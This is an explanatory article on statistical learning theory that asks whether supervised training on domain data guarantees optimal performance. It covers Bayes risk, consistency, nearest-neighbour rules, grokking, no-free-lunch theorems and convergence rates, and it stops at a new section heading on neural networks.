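# Can supervised training on domain-specific data guarantee optimal performance in that domain?

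## What does the claim say, and what does "converge" mean in it?

Supervised learning builds a predictor from examples that come with correct answers, called labels. A hospital might have ten thousand chest X-rays, each with a radiologist's diagnosis, or a bank might have old card payments marked as genuine or fraudulent. An algorithm searches for a rule that reproduces the labels from the inputs, and the hospital or bank then applies that rule to unlabeled inputs. The first stage of training a language model also fits this description, with the next word of a text as the label.

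A common claim is that a system trained with supervision on enough examples from one domain will converge to the best possible performance in that domain, as long as it is used on the same kind of data.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, went further, telling Beyer in *Unsupervised learning, attention, and other mysteries* that anyone who trains a very large and deep network on a lot of data "will almost necessarily succeed". Guerzhoy and Zhang (2018) taught a university course from Sutskever's slides under the heading "Success is the only possible outcome". But the same slides contain a warning that deep networks can overfit, and they list why these networks generalise as partly an open question.

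No one can test the claim without first choosing a measure for "best possible", and "converge" has at least five meanings in the field. Some of these kinds of convergence are easy to achieve and have little to do with good performance.

### Risk, Bayes risk and excess risk

In statistical learning theory, a domain is a probability distribution over pairs (X, Y), where X is an input and Y is its correct answer. The distribution determines how often each pair occurs. Training examples come from the training distribution, and the cases the system handles in use come from the deployment distribution. The proviso about "the same kind of data" amounts to assuming that these two distributions are equal.

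The theory also assumes that the examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that every example comes from the same distribution and no example affects which others turn up. Ten X-rays of one patient are not independent, and switching scanners halfway through the collection changes the distribution. Devroye, Györfi and Lugosi adopt the assumption throughout *A Probabilistic Theory of Pattern Recognition* (1996) and call it "a very strong assumption indeed". Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, because past examples can't help predict new cases unless they somehow represent them.

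A loss, written ℓ, is a number that scores how bad one prediction is. For yes-or-no questions the usual loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The risk of a predictor f is its average loss over a stated distribution:

R(f) = E[ ℓ(f(X), Y) ]

Here E is the average over all pairs (X, Y), weighted by how often they occur. With the 0-or-1 loss, the risk is the long-run error rate on new cases. Nobody can compute the risk exactly, because the distribution is unknown. An algorithm can instead compute the training loss, the average of ℓ over the n training examples.

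The Bayes risk is the lowest risk that any predictor can have on the distribution, given the inputs it sees. It is often above zero. Devroye and colleagues give the example of a doctor who measures only the water content of a patient's body. Dehydration can result from hot weather and too little to drink, or from severe diarrhoea, so the same measurement can have different correct answers, and no rule can be right every time.

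For a yes-or-no question, let η(x) be the probability that the answer is "yes" when the input is x. Answering "yes" at x is wrong with probability 1 − η(x), and answering "no" is wrong with probability η(x). The best predictor therefore answers "yes" wherever η(x) exceeds one half and "no" elsewhere, and the Bayes risk is the smaller of the two error probabilities, averaged over all inputs. When the answer is a number and the loss is the squared error, the best predictor outputs the average answer for each input, and the Bayes risk comes from the scatter of the answers around that average.

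"Optimal" is therefore always relative to a distribution, a loss and a set of inputs. Adding a blood test to the water measurement can lower the Bayes risk, so a predictor that was optimal without the test may no longer be optimal. Devroye and colleagues point out that no method can estimate the Bayes risk well for every distribution, however many examples it uses. An engineer who sees a 4% error rate therefore cannot, in general, tell from the data alone how much of it is avoidable.

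The avoidable part is the excess risk, which is a predictor's risk minus the Bayes risk. The claim can be stated precisely in terms of consistency. A learning method is consistent for a distribution if its risk approaches the Bayes risk as the number of examples grows. Holzmüller and Steinwart (2020), in *Training Two-Layer ReLU Networks with Gradient Descent is Inconsistent*, require that for every margin above zero, the probability of drawing a training set that leaves the excess risk at or above that margin goes to zero. A method that is consistent for every distribution is universally consistent, and such methods exist.

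### Where excess risk comes from

Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning* (2007), split excess risk into three parts. The split uses four predictors:

- b, the best predictor of all, whose risk is the Bayes risk;
- g, the predictor with the lowest risk within the family that the engineer has chosen, for instance all straight lines or all settings of one neural network;
- h, the predictor in that family with the lowest training loss;
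- t, the predictor that the training run actually returns.

The excess risk of t is then

R(t) − R(b) = [R(g) − R(b)] + [R(h) − R(g)] + [R(t) − R(h)]

and Bottou and Bousquet average each bracket over the random choice of training set. The approximation error, R(g) − R(b), is the price of a family that is too small: no straight line follows a curve, whatever the data. The estimation error, R(h) − R(g), arises because the examples are a finite sample, so that the predictor that fits them best is usually not the one that does best on new cases. The optimisation error, R(t) − R(h), arises because the training algorithm stops short of the lowest training loss.

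The phrase "enough examples" in the claim directly concerns only the estimation error. Under Bottou and Bousquet's conditions, the estimation error for a fixed family with d adjustable parameters, trained on n examples, is at most a constant times √(d/n), so four times as much data halves the bound. More data does not reduce the approximation error of a family that is too small. A larger family does, but it raises the estimation error at the same sample size and often makes the optimisation harder.

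Driving the optimisation error to zero is not always worthwhile, because the training loss is only an estimate of the risk, and precision beyond the accuracy of that estimate is wasted. Bottou and Bousquet compared ordinary gradient descent, which goes through all n examples before each adjustment of the parameters, with stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts them after a single random example. The stochastic method is the worse optimiser because it needs about ten times the computation for ten times the precision, while gradient descent needs only some additional passes through the data. But the stochastic method's computing time does not grow with n, at least in the leading term. When computing time is limited and data are plentiful, it can therefore use more examples and ends with the lower risk. Their analysis assumes a convex training loss, which is shaped roughly like a bowl with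 a single lowest point. The training loss of a neural network generally lacks that shape, and its optimisation error can be large and permanent.

### Five things called convergence

Engineers often say that training has converged when further steps hardly change the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A model can converge in this sense whether or not it performs well. Holzmüller and Steinwart, for example, proved that gradient descent on a simple type of network can settle on what is effectively a linear fit to data that follow a curve.

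A stricter sense of "converge" is that the training loss reaches its global minimum, the lowest value that any setting of the parameters can give. In the notation above, training has found h, so the optimisation error is zero. This does not change the other two parts of the excess risk.

Statisticians usually use "converge" to mean that the risk approaches the Bayes risk as the number of training examples grows, not the number of training steps. Each training set yields one finished predictor, and convergence is a property of the sequence of predictors trained on larger and larger sets.

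In online learning, a system makes a long sequence of decisions and updates itself on the results as it goes. Its regret is its total loss minus that of a comparison predictor on the same sequence, and convergence means that the average regret per decision goes to zero. Paul Christiano's essay *low stakes alignment* relies on the result that, with convex losses, stochastic gradient descent keeps the total regret over T decisions to the order of √T, so the average shrinks like 1/√T. Christiano expects something similar for neural networks but notes that there is no proof. Low regret means only that the system's loss is not much higher than the comparison predictor's, and that predictor may itself be far from optimal.

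Lastly, engineers say that a model has converged when its accuracy or loss on examples held back from training levels off. This plateau can mean that the model has reached the Bayes risk, but it can also mean that the model family is too small, that the optimiser has settled on a poor solution, or that progress has paused.

The claim requires "converge" in the statistician's sense, where a predictor's risk approaches the Bayes risk. "Best possible performance in the domain" means the Bayes risk on the training distribution, and only this sense of "converge" compares the predictor's performance on new cases with that risk. However, the evidence people offer for the claim usually concerns the training loss or a flat curve.

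### A worked example: copying the nearest neighbour

One of the oldest methods of machine learning can converge in one sense but not in another. Suppose every input has a true yes-or-no answer, and an annotator records the wrong one with probability 0.1, independently each time. The same annotator labels new cases, so the risk is the probability that a prediction disagrees with the annotator's label, even if that label is wrong. The best predictor always gives the true answer. It disagrees with the label only when the annotator is wrong, so its risk, the Bayes risk, is 0.10.

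*Nearest Neighbor Pattern Classification* (Cover and Hart, 1967) analyses the nearest-neighbour rule, which stores all the training examples and gives each new input the label of the closest stored one. The closest stored example to any training input is that input itself. So if no input occurs twice with different labels, the rule returns the recorded label for every training input, and its training loss is zero, the lowest possible.

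For a new input x the calculation takes three steps.

1. As the number of examples grows, the nearest one gets arbitrarily close to x. Any small region around x that has some probability p of containing an example is empty after n draws with probability (1 − p) to the power n, which goes to zero.
2. An input that close to x almost always has the same true answer. Its recorded label therefore behaves like a second, independent attempt by the same annotator to label x.
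3. The rule errs when the two attempts disagree, which happens when the annotator slips on exactly one of them. The probability is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18.

The risk converges to 0.18. The course notes of Davenport and Romberg (2017) derive the general result that, at each input, the error of the rule tends to twice the product of the probabilities of the two labels. Cover and Hart concluded that the limit is at most 2R(1 − R), where R is the Bayes risk. They needed some conditions on the distribution, but *On the Inequality of Cover and Hart in Nearest Neighbor Discrimination* (Devroye, 1981) gives proofs that hold for all distributions.

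Here is how the example fares under each meaning of convergence.

| Meaning of "converge" | Nearest-neighbour rule with 10% wrong labels |
|---|---|
| The parameters stop moving | Trivially: the rule only stores examples and adjusts nothing |
| The training loss reaches its global minimum | Yes, at zero, for every sample size |
| The risk approaches the Bayes risk | No: 0.18 against 0.10 |
| The average regret goes to zero | No: it tends to 0.08 when the comparison predictor gives the true answers |
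| The measured curve goes flat | Yes, at 0.18 |

In the three-part split, the missing 0.08 is estimation error. The family is not too small, because the rule can draw a boundary of any shape given enough examples, and the training loss is already at its minimum. The estimation error does not shrink as examples are added because the rule has no fixed number of parameters. It stores the label of every new example, and one in ten labels is wrong.

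The training loss can be a poor guide, because letting the three nearest examples vote improves the predictions while worsening the fit to the training data. For a new input with plenty of data, at least two of the three labels are wrong with probability 0.028, and the risk is about 0.122, much closer to the Bayes risk than 0.18. The training loss rises from zero to about 0.09, because two neighbours now outvote a training example whenever both disagree with it. If the number of voters keeps growing, but more slowly than the number of examples, the risk converges to the Bayes risk for every distribution. Stone proved this universal consistency theorem in 1977.

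The nearest-neighbour rule can still be a good method. Cover (1982), in *This Week's Citation Classic*, summed up the result by saying that the nearest neighbour holds, in a sense, half the classification information in an infinite sample. When the labels contain no errors and the inputs determine the answers, the Bayes risk and the limit of the rule's risk are both zero, so a benchmark with such labels would not reveal the problem. For a Bayes risk of R, the bound allows a gap of up to R(1 − 2R) between the two. This gap is largest at R = 0.25, where the rule's risk can converge to 0.375.

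### Grokking: a flat curve that was not the end

The nearest-neighbour curve stays flat permanently, but a neural network's curve can flatten and later move again. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, to complete tables of arithmetic. One task was division modulo 97, where numbers wrap around after 96 as hours do on a clock face. The network was trained on half of the equations in the table and had to fill in the rest.

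Training accuracy was close to perfect in fewer than 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the unseen equations barely moved until about 100,000 steps and came close to perfect only near one million. An observer who stopped at step 50,000 would have seen a network that had only memorised its examples. Power and colleagues called the late improvement grokking. The wait depended on the amount of data. On a related task, when the network had between 25% and 30% of the table, removing one percentage point of the data lengthened the typical wait by 40% to 50%.

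Training for longer does not always help. On one of the more complicated operations, the network never got past memorisation within the allotted steps, even when trained on 95% of the table. For a long time, the accuracy curve of a network that will grok looks much like that of one that will not. Other measurements can sometimes distinguish them. In the division run, the loss on unseen equations was rising while the accuracy stayed flat. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theory text, notes that a network's internal representations can keep changing after the training loss makes the task look nearly solved.

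Later work has explained at least part of the delay. Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026) proved in *To Grok Grokking* that all the stages occur in ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large parameters. The model fits the training data early, predicts badly on new data for a long time, and eventually reaches an arbitrarily small error. They also bounded the length of the delay and showed that suitable training settings can remove it, so they attribute grokking to particular training conditions rather than to an inherent fault of deep learning.

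Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, isolate the mechanism in a model with two kinds of input. One feature determines the label exactly but is very weak, and the many others are pure noise. In any finite training set, some of the noise matches the labels by chance, and training picks up these matches quickly because the noise is strong. The weight on the weak feature grows slowly, over a time roughly inversely proportional to the feature's strength. The Bayes risk is zero however weak the feature is, so the flat stretch reflects only the speed of learning. In this model, grokking doesn't require the penalty on large parameters, and too strong a penalty prevents the network from ever reaching the target accuracy. With more noise features than examples, accuracy on new cases ends at the level of chance. Both proofs concern models far simpler than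 a transformer, though Xu and colleagues found that their bounds also described the delay in some non-linear networks.

### How strong a guarantee

The word "guarantee" also covers statements of very different strength, even once the meaning of "converge" is settled.

Consistency guarantees that the excess risk becomes small as the amount of data grows without limit. The theorem gives no sample size at which this happens, so a consistent method can still be useless at every amount of data that anyone will ever collect. Devroye and colleagues note that no rate of convergence holds for all distributions, so even a better proof could not provide such a sample size without further assumptions about the domain.

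A more useful guarantee holds at a stated sample size with a stated probability. For a method that picks the predictor with the fewest training errors from a fixed family, Devroye and colleagues give this bound on the chance of ending more than ε above the lowest risk in the family:

8 (nⱽ + 1) e^(−nε²/128)

V is the VC dimension, a whole number that measures how rich the family is, and it equals 3 for straight-line boundaries in a plane. The formula requires about 2.5 million examples for 95% confidence that the learned line's error rate is within five percentage points of the best line's. The remaining 5% allows for an unlucky draw of the training set. Most real problems need far fewer examples, because the bound has to hold even for the worst possible distribution. The guarantee is relative to the best line, not the Bayes risk, so it doesn't cover approximation error.

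Both are statements about averages. A predictor with a risk of 0.001 might err on a random thousandth of its cases, or it might always fail on one type of case that makes up a thousandth of the domain. *Distributional Analysis* (Roughgarden, 2020) describes the same tension in algorithm design, where a method tuned to perform well on average for one distribution can depend too closely on that distribution, and some problems call for a more robust analysis.

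The strongest kind of guarantee covers every input, so it holds no matter how often each input occurs. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) comes close to this for a small model with 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) valid inputs. The proofs divide the inputs into groups and bound the performance on each group, which gives a bound for any distribution over the valid inputs.

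*Attention at Absolute Zero* (2026) reports proofs, with no limit on input size, about small trained components of language models that answer yes-or-no questions about people in a family from a set of statements. All 23 training runs that learned the task passed a check. It established that the component never gives a false "yes" and that it answers correctly at every size its number of processing loops can handle, for questions about two different people. Five other runs failed the check. One of them had answered all 3,000 random test cases correctly when allowed to run as long as it needed. In actual use, the model reads the answer after a fixed number of loops, and under that limit the component was wrong for chains of four or more statements.

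These proofs apply to finished components. They do not show that training will produce a component that passes, and the five failures show that it sometimes does not. The proofs also take the component's input as given, so how accurately the language model extracts that input from a text must still be measured.

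## Does enough data guarantee the best possible predictions?

Enough data guarantees the best possible predictions if the training method is universally consistent, even if the engineer knows nothing about the domain in advance. However, no fixed number of examples is enough for every domain.

### Stone's theorem

Until 1977 nobody knew whether a universally consistent method existed, as von Luxburg and Schölkopf recount in *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008). Stone (1977), in *Consistent Nonparametric Regression*, answered the question with a general result about methods that predict by averaging stored labels, with more weight on some examples than on others. The best-known case is nearest-neighbour voting. Suppose each input is a list of d numbers, there are n examples, and the k nearest of them vote. If

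k → ∞ and k/n → 0 as n → ∞,

then the risk converges to the Bayes risk for every distribution.

Setting k to the square root of n meets both conditions. Increasing the data from 10,000 examples to a million raises the number of neighbours that vote from 100 to 1,000, but lowers their share of the data from 1% to 0.1%. The same conditions are enough when the answers are numbers with a finite mean and the method averages them, as Devroye and Györfi note in *On the strong universal consistency of nearest neighbor regression function estimates* (1994).

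### Why averaging over ever closer neighbours works

As before, η(x) is the probability that the answer is "yes" at input x. The share of "yes" labels among the k neighbours of x estimates η(x). The proof shows in four steps that this estimate becomes accurate.

1. A good estimate is enough. The vote gives a worse answer than the best predictor only when the estimate and η(x) fall on opposite sides of one half. The worse answer raises the error probability at x by twice the distance between η(x) and one half. This is at most twice the error of the estimate, so the excess risk goes to zero if the average error of the estimate does.
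2. More voters reduce the effect of chance. The share of "yes" among k independent labels has a standard deviation of at most 1/(2√k), which is 0.05 for 100 voters and 0.005 for 10,000. This step needs k → ∞.
3. Closer voters are more relevant. The neighbours' labels reflect the probabilities at their own positions, not at x. Because k/n → 0, the neighbourhood contains an ever smaller share of the distribution and shrinks towards x. Wherever η is continuous, the neighbours' probabilities therefore approach η(x).
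4. Irregular domains do not break the argument. The function η may jump from one input to the next, but it always agrees with some continuous function outside a set of inputs with very small probability. Examples from that set could still do damage if they were neighbours of a great many inputs. Stone proved a geometric lemma that excludes this: among any collection of points in d dimensions, one point can be among the k nearest neighbours of at most a constant times k others, and the constant depends only on d.

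Both conditions on k matter. In the earlier example with 10% wrong labels, a fixed k of 11 is almost optimal, because the majority of the 11 neighbours is wrong with a probability of about 0.0003. But where 60% of the labels are "yes", the majority is "no" about a quarter of the time, which raises the risk from the optimal 0.40 to 0.449. Any fixed k leaves a similar gap where the labels are closely divided. At the other extreme, if k equals n, every new input gets the same answer, the majority label of the whole training set.

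### Other methods and the limits of the theorem

Methods other than nearest neighbours can also be universally consistent. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf describe one in which the engineer chooses the predictor with the lowest training loss from a family that grows with the data. The family must grow slowly enough for the estimation error to vanish, and it must eventually contain a close approximation to any predictor, so that the approximation error vanishes too. Polynomials whose degree rises slowly with n are one such family.

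*The Theory and Practice of Highly Scalable Gaussian Process Regression* (Allison, Maciazek and Stephenson, 2026) extends such guarantees to a method for very large datasets, which fits a small statistical model to the m nearest neighbours of each new input. With m fixed, the squared error converges to the noise in the answers times (1 + 1/m), so with ten neighbours it stays 10% above the optimum however much data is added. If m grows with the number of training examples n while m/n goes to zero, the error converges to the optimum. Simulations with more than 10¹¹ examples agreed with the predicted convergence.

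The theorem has limits even when training and deployment data match. It covers only inputs with a finite number of dimensions. *Applying Supervised Learning Algorithms and a New Feature Selection Method* (2014) cites a counterexample by Cérou and Guyader in which nearest-neighbour voting is not consistent for a distribution with infinitely many dimensions. The theorem also requires independent examples. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf report that universal consistency is impossible for the broad class of stationary ergodic data streams, whose statistics do not change over time but whose examples may depend on one another.

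### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorems show why a universal guarantee cannot specify a sample size. For example, a task with 20 yes-or-no features has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible inputs. If all inputs are equally likely and a single coin flip permanently sets the correct answer for each one, the Bayes risk is zero, since every input has one correct answer.

A training set of 10,000 examples covers less than 1% of the inputs. The answers to the other 99% are independent of the training set, so any learning method gets half of them wrong on average. Its expected error, averaged over all possible answer tables, is at least 0.495, so at least one table must give an error that high. A method that always outputs that table would make no errors on the same task.

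The textbook form of the theorem uses a set of inputs at least twice as large as the sample, so at least half of the inputs are unseen, and guessing on them gives an overall expected error of at least 1/4. *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) uses this average to show that, for any learner, there is a task with a perfect solution on which the learner has an error of at least 1/10 with probability at least 1/10. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf give a stronger version, in which the expected error can be arbitrarily close to 1/2.

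This is consistent with Stone's theorem, which fixes the distribution first and then lets n grow. In the example, after about 5.2 million examples fewer than 0.7% of the inputs remain unseen, and a method that memorises the answers gets about 0.3% of new cases wrong. The no-free-lunch theorem instead fixes n first and then chooses the distribution. Someone who knows that the engineer has 5.2 million examples can choose a task with 40 features, which has about a trillion possible inputs, and the error rate is again close to one half.

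A common objection is that real domains do not look like tables of coin flips. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf accept this and conclude that a learning guarantee requires an assumption that excludes such tables, for instance that nearby inputs tend to have the same answer. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) calls the assumption built into a method its inductive bias, which determines the situations in which the method performs well. Some methods are still better than others, but none is best, because for any method there is another that does well in all the same situations and in additional ones.

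The same reasoning applies to choosing between methods by testing them. In cross-validation, an engineer holds back parts of the training data in turn and keeps the method that best predicts the held-back data. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) argues that a rival selection procedure must beat cross-validation on "as many" possible tasks as it loses on, weighted by performance, although tasks on which the rival wins are hard to construct. How well a procedure generalises depends on how closely its assumptions match the tasks that actually occur.

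### Convergence can be arbitrarily slow

Devroye (1982), in *Any Discrimination Rule Can Have an Arbitrarily Bad Probability of Error*, proved that convergence can be arbitrarily slow even on a single fixed distribution, not only when a new distribution is chosen for each sample size. The fixed case is the relevant one in practice, because a real domain stays the same while the engineer collects more data.

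The theorem applies to any learning method and any sequence of positive numbers a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on that goes to zero, however slowly. For each such pair, there is one distribution, the same for every n, on which the method's error exceeds the Bayes risk by more than aₙ for infinitely many sample sizes n. For example, aₙ could be 1 divided by the number of digits in n, which at a trillion examples is still 1/13, or nearly eight percentage points.

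Nearest-neighbour voting still converges on such a distribution, by Stone's theorem, but nobody can say in advance when its error will be small. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf attribute this to the approximation error. For a fixed family, the estimation error shrinks at a rate that holds for all distributions, but no such rate exists for how fast a growing family approaches the best predictor.

### Three possible rates

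Faster rates are possible if the engineer knows that the correct rule belongs to a particular family. In *A Theory of Universal Learning*, Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020) assume that the family contains rules whose error on the data distribution is zero or arbitrarily close to it. They look for the fastest rate at which a single method can reduce expected error on every distribution that meets this assumption. Apart from trivial families with fewer than three rules, they find only three possible rates.

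| Best possible rate | Expected error after n examples | Example of a family |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | At most C·e^(−cn) | Any finite list of rules |
| Linear | At most C/n | "Yes" above some threshold, "no" below it |
| Arbitrarily slow | Goes to zero at no guaranteed rate | All possible rules |

Error can fall exponentially with the number of examples when a finite amount of data can eliminate every wrong rule. Suppose there are 1,000 candidate rules, one of them is perfect, and each of the others errs on at least 5% of cases. The probability that a given wrong rule fits n examples is at most 0.95ⁿ, so the probability that any wrong rule fits them all is at most 1,000 × 0.95ⁿ. This bound is about 3.5% for 200 examples and 0.02% for 300. If no wrong rule fits, only the perfect rule remains, and a learner that uses it makes no errors.

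However much data a learner has, it can only narrow a threshold down to the gap between the highest "no" and the lowest "yes". If the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a learner that places the threshold halfway across this gap has an expected error of about 1/(2n) after n examples. *Strong Minimax Lower Bounds for Learning* (Antos and Lugosi, 1998) proves that this can't be improved much. For rules with k separate thresholds, every learning method has some fixed rule on which its expected error comes within any chosen margin of k/(2n), or exceeds it, for infinitely many n. The paper extends the result to straight-line boundaries, balls and some neural networks.

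Bousquet and colleagues used a question game to separate the rates. A questioner names one input after another and receives a "yes" or "no" for each. The questioner can continue as long as either answer would fit some rule in the family, given the earlier answers. With a finite list of rules, each answer eliminates at least one, so the game must end. The game can go on forever for thresholds, because the questioner can keep halving the remaining interval. Families without such an endless game have exponential rates. A more complex version of the game separates linear rates from arbitrarily slow ones.

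The constants C and c depend on the distribution, which the engineer does not know. If one of the 1,000 candidate rules erred on only one case in a million, the engineer would need millions of examples to rule it out with confidence. So the engineer can't use exponential convergence to work out how many examples are needed either. The result also doesn't cover noisy labels, such as those from the annotator with a 10% error rate. Bousquet and colleagues expected their ideas to extend to noise but left that to future work.

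### How a restricted family provides a sample size

An engineer who wants to know how many examples are enough needs a single bound that holds for every distribution. PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning studies such bounds. "Approximately" allows an error of ε, and "probably" allows a failure probability of δ. *Lower Bounds in Pattern Recognition and Learning* (Devroye and Lugosi, 1995) defines the required sample size N(ε, δ) so that, with at least that many examples from any distribution, the probability that the learned rule's error exceeds that of the best rule in the family by ε or more is at most δ.

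Whether N exists depends on the family's VC dimension V, the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way. Straight lines can split three points in a triangle in all 8 ways but can't split any four points in all 16, so V = 3. A family with a small V can't fit arbitrary labels, so a good fit to many examples is evidence that the rule is right.

If the family contains a perfect rule, Antos and Lugosi give this bound on the chance that a rule from the family fits all n examples but still has an error of ε or more:

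2 (2en/V)ⱽ 2^(−nε/2)

Here e is about 2.718. The first factors bound the number of ways the family can label the data, and the last factor shrinks as each labeling is tested on more examples. For straight lines with ε = δ = 0.05, the formula requires about 1,600 examples. If only the average error matters, a suitable method keeps it to at most V/n, so 60 examples are enough for an average error of 5% with straight lines. No method can improve on V/n by more than a constant factor for every distribution.

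The bound for noisy labels in the previous section required 2.5 million examples for a similar accuracy. Much of the difference comes from loose constants, but part comes from the noise itself. Devroye and Lugosi proved that when even the best rule makes errors, the worst-case sample size grows like 1/ε² instead of 1/ε, where ε is the permitted gap to the best rule. Halving ε then takes four times as much data instead of twice as much.

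If V is infinite, no such N exists, but the error can still fall quickly for each distribution. In an example from Antos and Lugosi, each rule in the family labels some finite list of numbers "yes" and all others "no". If a learner labels "yes" only the numbers it has already seen labelled "yes", its error falls exponentially for every distribution as the sample grows. But the list can be of any length, so no single sample size works for all distributions.

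Like the earlier bound, these sample sizes concern how close the learned rule comes to the best rule in the family. The training data alone cannot guarantee that this best rule is close to optimal.

### Smoothness and the number of dimensions

Another common assumption is that the answer changes gradually with the input. Suppose moving the input by a distance r changes the average answer by at most a constant times r^q, with q between 0 and 1. A larger q means a smoother relationship. For numerical answers and squared error, the number of input dimensions d affects how quickly the error of nearest-neighbour averaging falls as data is added.

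If the inputs fill a unit cube evenly, the k nearest neighbours occupy a share k/n of it. A small cube with that volume has sides of length (k/n)^(1/d). The neighbours' average answers therefore differ from the one at x by about (k/n)^(q/d), which contributes (k/n)^(2q/d) to the squared error. Noise in the labels contributes about 1/k. More neighbours reduce the noise but lie farther away, and the best balance is to make the two contributions equal. This gives k = n^(2q/(2q+d)) and an excess risk of the order of

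n^(−2q/(2q+d))

Allison and colleagues proved that their method reaches this rate when its settings match the smoothness of the domain. They credit Stone with showing in 1982 that no method can guarantee a better rate for all functions of a given smoothness. The following figures are for q = 1.

| Dimensions d | Side of a cube that holds 1% of the data | Excess risk falls like | Data needed to halve it |
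|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | n^(−2/3) | 2.8 times as much |
| 10 | 0.63 | n^(−1/6) | 64 times as much |
| 100 | 0.95 | n^(−1/51) | about 2 × 10¹⁵ times as much |

In 100 dimensions, a cube containing only 1% of the data spans almost the full range of every feature, so even the nearest neighbours are far away. Statisticians call this the curse of dimensionality. The formula also holds for larger values of q, which describe smoother functions with several well-behaved derivatives. The excess risk falls faster for these functions, although plain averaging no longer reaches the rate. With d = 10 and q = 5, the excess risk falls like 1/√n, so four times as much data halves it.

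High-dimensional domains may also have structure that smoothness does not capture. Novikov (2026), in *Learning Curves in Natural and Artificial Systems*, notes that deep networks can avoid the curse of dimensionality when the correct function is a composition of simpler ones. This is a further assumption about the domain, and even if such a function exists, training may not find it.

### A domain with endless rare cases

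In the smooth setting, examples help with nearby cases, but in many domains some knowledge does not carry over this way. Knowing the plural of one irregular noun, for example, does not reveal the plural of another. *Learning Curve Theory* (Hutter, 2021) presents a simple model of such a domain, with infinitely many separate cases, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, each with one correct answer. The learner stores every answer it sees, repeats it when the case recurs, and errs on every case it has not seen.

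Let case i occur with a probability proportional to 1/i². The sum of 1/i² over all i is π²/6, so the probabilities are pᵢ = c/i² with c = 6/π² ≈ 0.608. The learner errs on case i if the case comes up now, which has probability pᵢ, and was absent from all n examples, which has probability (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ. The expected error is therefore

E(n) = Σ pᵢ (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ

For large n, (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ is close to e^(−npᵢ), and an integral approximates the sum:

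E(n) ≈ ∫ (c/x²) e^(−nc/x²) dx, with x running from 0 to infinity

Substituting u = √(nc)/x turns this into √(c/n) times the integral of e^(−u²) from 0 to infinity, which is √π/2. The result is

E(n) ≈ ½ √(cπ) / √n = ½ √(6/π) / √n ≈ 0.69/√n

Novikov's general formula for such domains gives the same constant. Hutter prints 0.886 instead, which corresponds to weights of exactly 1/i². Those weights add up to about 1.64, so they need rescaling before they can serve as probabilities.

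The learner gets about 0.7% of new cases wrong after 10,000 examples and about 0.07% wrong after a million. It has stored roughly 140 different answers at the first point and 1,400 at the second. Each halving of the error takes four times as much data. Because the method is consistent, its expected error keeps falling toward the Bayes risk, which is zero here. But every term in the sum is positive for every n, so the expected error does not reach zero at any finite sample size.

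The rate depends on how common the rare cases are. If the probabilities fall like 1/i^(1+β), the error in Hutter's calculation is of order n^(−β/(1+β)). With β = 1, this is the 1/√n above. With β = 0.1, rare cases make up much more of the domain, and halving the error takes about 2,000 times as much data. With even heavier tails, the error falls more slowly still, so convergence can be arbitrarily slow even without noisy or contrived labels. In a domain with finitely many equally likely cases, the error falls exponentially.

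Novikov concludes that the shape of a learning curve depends mainly on how often different situations occur, and only secondarily on the learner. The formula for this curve appeared in work on debugging, assembly and repair before deep learning researchers found it independently. Novikov also shows that differences between learners, or between the speeds at which training corrects different parts of the error, can produce curves of the same shape. An engineer can't tell from the curve alone which mechanism produced it, so explaining the measured curves of real systems requires other evidence.

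The model leaves out generalisation, as Novikov acknowledges. A learner that can work out unseen answers from a shared pattern will do better than 0.69/√n, so the formula applies to the parts of a domain that have no such pattern. The model also assumes perfect memory. In a version where the learner masters a situation with probability w when it comes up and forgets it with probability u, the share of situations it handles correctly levels off at w/(w + u). With w = 0.9 and u = 0.1, that share levels off at 90%, however long training continues.

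### When rare mistakes have no maximum cost

In all the yes-or-no examples above, the loss from a mistake is at most 1, so errors on very rare cases add little to the average loss. *Realizable Bayes-Consistency for General Metric Losses* (Tsir Cohen, Hanneke and Kontorovich, 2026) proves that consistency itself can be impossible when the loss has no upper limit, even if the labels contain no noise and the family contains a perfect predictor.

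In their example, inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and this range is divided into intervals of length 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. One coin flip per interval decides whether the correct answer throughout interval k is 0 or 2^(2k+1). The loss is the distance between the prediction and the correct answer. Any finite training set misses infinitely many intervals. In a missed interval k, any prediction is at least 2^(2k) away from one of the two possible answers. A new input falls in that interval with probability 2^(−k), so the interval adds at least 2^k to the risk with probability at least one half. Infinitely many intervals contribute this much, so the risk is infinite at every sample size, although the Bayes risk is zero.

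With a 0-or-1 loss, the same domain is easy because the unseen intervals cover an ever smaller part of the range, so the error of a learner that memorises one answer per interval goes to zero. Tsir Cohen and colleagues also showed that, under mild technical assumptions, a consistent method exists for a family exactly when the family does not allow a certain kind of endless question game. The game is like the one Bousquet and colleagues used, and the distance between its two possible answers grows without limit, which cannot happen if the loss is capped.

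## Does training a neural network find the best predictions?

Training a neural network does not always find the best predictions. For some specially designed networks, gradient training provably reaches the Bayes risk, the lowest expected loss any predictor can achieve, as the amount of data grows. For networks closer to those used in practice, mathematicians have proved that training can miss the best predictions. On some simple tasks, the network learns nothing useful in a reasonable time, even with unlimited examples from the right distribution.

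A neural network consists of neurons, each of which multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds another adjustable number called the bias, and applies a fixed function to the sum. A common choice is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The neurons form layers, and each layer passes its results to the next. The width of a network is the number of neurons in a layer, and the depth is the number of layers. Training usually starts from random weights. Gradient descent then changes all the weights and biases in small steps, each in the direction that lowers the training loss fastest.

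### Very wide networks can fit any training set

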